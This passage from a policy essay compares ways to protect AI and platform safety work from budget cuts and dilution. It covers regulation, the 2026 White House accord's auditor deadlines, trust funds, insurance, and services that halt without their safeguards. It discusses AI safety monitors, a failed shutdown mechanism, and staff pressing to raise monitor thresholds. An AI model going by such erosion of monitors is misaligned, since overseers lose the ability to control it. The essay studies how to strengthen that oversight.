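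The EU AI Act's *post-market monitoring* duty applies to systems the law classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider must keep gathering evidence on whether the system still meets the law's requirements, much as safety performance indicators test the claims in a safety case. The duty is not yet in force because an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

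California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. This gives legal force to promises that companies could previously abandon without penalty. But each developer writes its own framework and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a launch is worth $10 million a day, as in the earlier invented example, delaying it for three hours would cost the developer more than that penalty.

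Audits can show whether a company is keeping up its safety work. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, even if nobody has complained. A single audit can confirm that a monitoring team exists, but not that it will still be large enough a year later.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection that companies should have: internal controls that monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outsider who assesses them, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the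 company fixes any faults.

The accord is well suited to detecting decay because the internal team and the outside auditor would check whether controls are working, not just whether they exist. It also sends their findings to directors, who don't have to meet launch dates as managers do. But it originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the White House announced dates agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

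An AI lab would only have to sign a contract to meet the deadline for hiring auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments also don't specify how often audits should be repeated, what access auditors should have or how much a company should spend. A single two-week audit could satisfy the wording almost as well as quarterly audits.

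The accord's commitments are voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms similarly. A public promise to the president may still have some influence on the companies, and the accord allows that its measures might eventually become law. No deadline has passed yet, so there are no results to judge. A good early sign would be a contract that pays the auditor for several years, lets the auditor choose what to test, and can't be cancelled because of an unwelcome finding.

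### Money that managers can't divert

A reserved fund stops managers from spending safety money elsewhere, whereas an auditor can report that a budget is too small. US nuclear operators must show that they can pay to dismantle their reactors. Many build up a trust fund outside their control while the plant is still earning money. They report the balance at least every two years, and they can't use the fund to cover other expenses in a bad quarter.

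Decommissioning is a large bill at the end of a plant's life, unlike the daily cost of a review queue. An AI company could still apply the same idea by putting several years of red-teaming or monitoring money into a trust whose trustees hire the testers. This would protect the testers from sudden budget cuts and make them less dependent on the managers whose models they test.

A fixed fund gives much less protection against dilution. Ignoring interest and inflation, a monitoring team that costs $5 million a year needs $50 million for ten years. If its workload and cost grow by 20 percent a year, it needs about $130 million, and the $50 million runs out early in the seventh year. OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power for safety research had the same flaw. A contribution for every million requests or every mile driven would grow with the workload. It would still be too large if better technology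 made each request cheaper to check, so trustees would need some power to adjust the rate.

### Liability and insurance

A government can make it expensive to neglect safety work, instead of protecting a budget for it. Caskey and Ozel's research offers some support for this approach, since they found a weaker link between earnings pressure and injuries where injuries cost employers more.

US hospitals offer a less certain example. In 2008 Medicare, the government health insurance programme mainly for older people, stopped reimbursing hospitals for certain conditions that patients acquire during their stay. This gave hospitals a financial reason to prevent them. Between 2004 and 2011, registered-nurse hours per patient day on general wards rose by 22.9 percent nationally. *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes* suggests that policy changes, including this one, may partly explain the rise. But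 the period began four years before Medicare's change, and several states passed staffing laws during it, so the figure doesn't show how much of the rise the payment rule caused.

Premiums based on past accidents don't rise during the grace period after a cut in upkeep, because no accidents have happened yet. The insurer therefore has to check the upkeep itself. Since the nineteenth century, boiler insurers have inspected the boilers they cover, because an inspection costs far less than an explosion. An insurer of driverless taxis could ask for staffing records and charge more when waits for remote assistance grow.

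Making companies pay for neglect is harder when nobody can trace the harm. A court can connect a crash to a particular car, but a user who saw more hateful posts because a platform cut moderators would have trouble proving a loss. Insurers also have few past cases for pricing the risk of a rare disaster caused by an AI model, and limited liability caps what the owners can lose. Liability therefore works best for harms that are frequent, visible and small enough for the company to cover.

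### Designing out the upkeep

The surest way to protect safety from budget cuts is to remove the need for recurring work. Waymo's software update for power cuts is a partial example. Engineers can't remove that need when people keep inventing new scams or attacks, but they can connect a safeguard to the service so that the service can't run without it.

If a service stops whenever its monitor does, as with OpenAI's Control Room, the company has no grace period, because it loses money the same day.

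Older industries allow a limited time for repairs. If a reactor's emergency generator stays out of service for longer than the plant's licence allows, the operator must shut the reactor down. US airlines may fly with some equipment broken, but must fix it within a set time, such as three days for some items and ten for others. These rules let a company keep operating with a minor fault but stop it from leaving the fault unrepaired indefinitely.

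A service that stops whenever a safeguard is down will be available less of the time. If the safeguard is down 0.5 percent of the time, the service will be down for at least 44 hours a year. If the service needs three such safeguards and they fail independently, it will be down for about 131 hours. Adding a backup for a single safeguard cuts the 44 hours to about 13 minutes, provided the two never fail from the same cause, but the company then has to maintain both.

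A stopped service can also be dangerous, as when waiting Waymo cars blocked emergency vehicles during the San Francisco blackout. Stopping a chatbot may be harmless to most users but not to a hospital that relies on it. Designers therefore have to define the safe condition for each setting. For a robotaxi, it might mean finishing the current trip, pulling off the road and refusing new passengers.

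A gradual limit can avoid a sudden halt. A robotaxi company could let its software dispatch only as many cars as the agents on duty can support during a surge. If three agents didn't show up, some cars would stay in the depot, and the company would lose fares instead of letting waits for an agent grow. This would especially help against dilution, because the fleet couldn't outgrow its support. But the company would have to recalculate the limit as its software changed, and a manager who controlled the limit could raise it.

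People tend to bypass a safeguard that stops their work too often. If an AI monitor halts 100 research runs a week and 99 of them are harmless, researchers will press for a higher threshold or an exemption. Safeguards also need regular tests, because a shutdown mechanism can fail when it is needed, as OpenAI's did in September 2026.

### Matching the remedy to the problem

The ratings below are judgments from how each remedy works. The last column gives the most relevant evidence.

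| Remedy | Against a cut | Against dilution | Against harmful substitution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Strong if enforced | Strong, since staff must grow with the workload | Blocks good replacements as well as bad ones | Fewer deaths in Queensland; no clear benefit in California |
| Adjustable maintenance interval | Strong if enforced | Strong when based on use | Depends on the regulator's review | Flight 261 shows how repeated extensions can go wrong |
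| Published staffing figures | Weak to moderate | Weak without workload figures | Weak without accuracy figures | Platforms cut moderators despite publishing counts |
| Continuing legal duties and repeated audits | Moderate to strong | Moderate, if auditors measure workload | Strong if auditors test results | The accord's first deadlines are still ahead |
| Reserved fund | Strong while the money lasts | Weak unless payments grow with use | Depends on the trustees | Nuclear decommissioning, which is a final bill rather than daily upkeep |
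| Liability and insurance | Moderate for visible harm | Moderate if premiums reflect workload | Moderate for visible harm | Earnings pressure harmed workers less where injuries cost employers more |
| Service stops or shrinks without the safeguard | Strong | Strong if the limit depends on capacity | Weak if a poor replacement counts as working | OpenAI's failed shutdown shows the need for testing |

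Harmful substitution is the hardest of the three to prevent, because a company can replace reviewers with worse software and still report that every case received a review. None of the nurse studies tested replacing people with AI. A regulator could require a company to compare the reviewers and the software on the same random sample of cases, with independent people judging the results, before it dismisses the reviewers. The company would have to repeat the comparison after major updates and keep enough skilled reviewers to do the judging.
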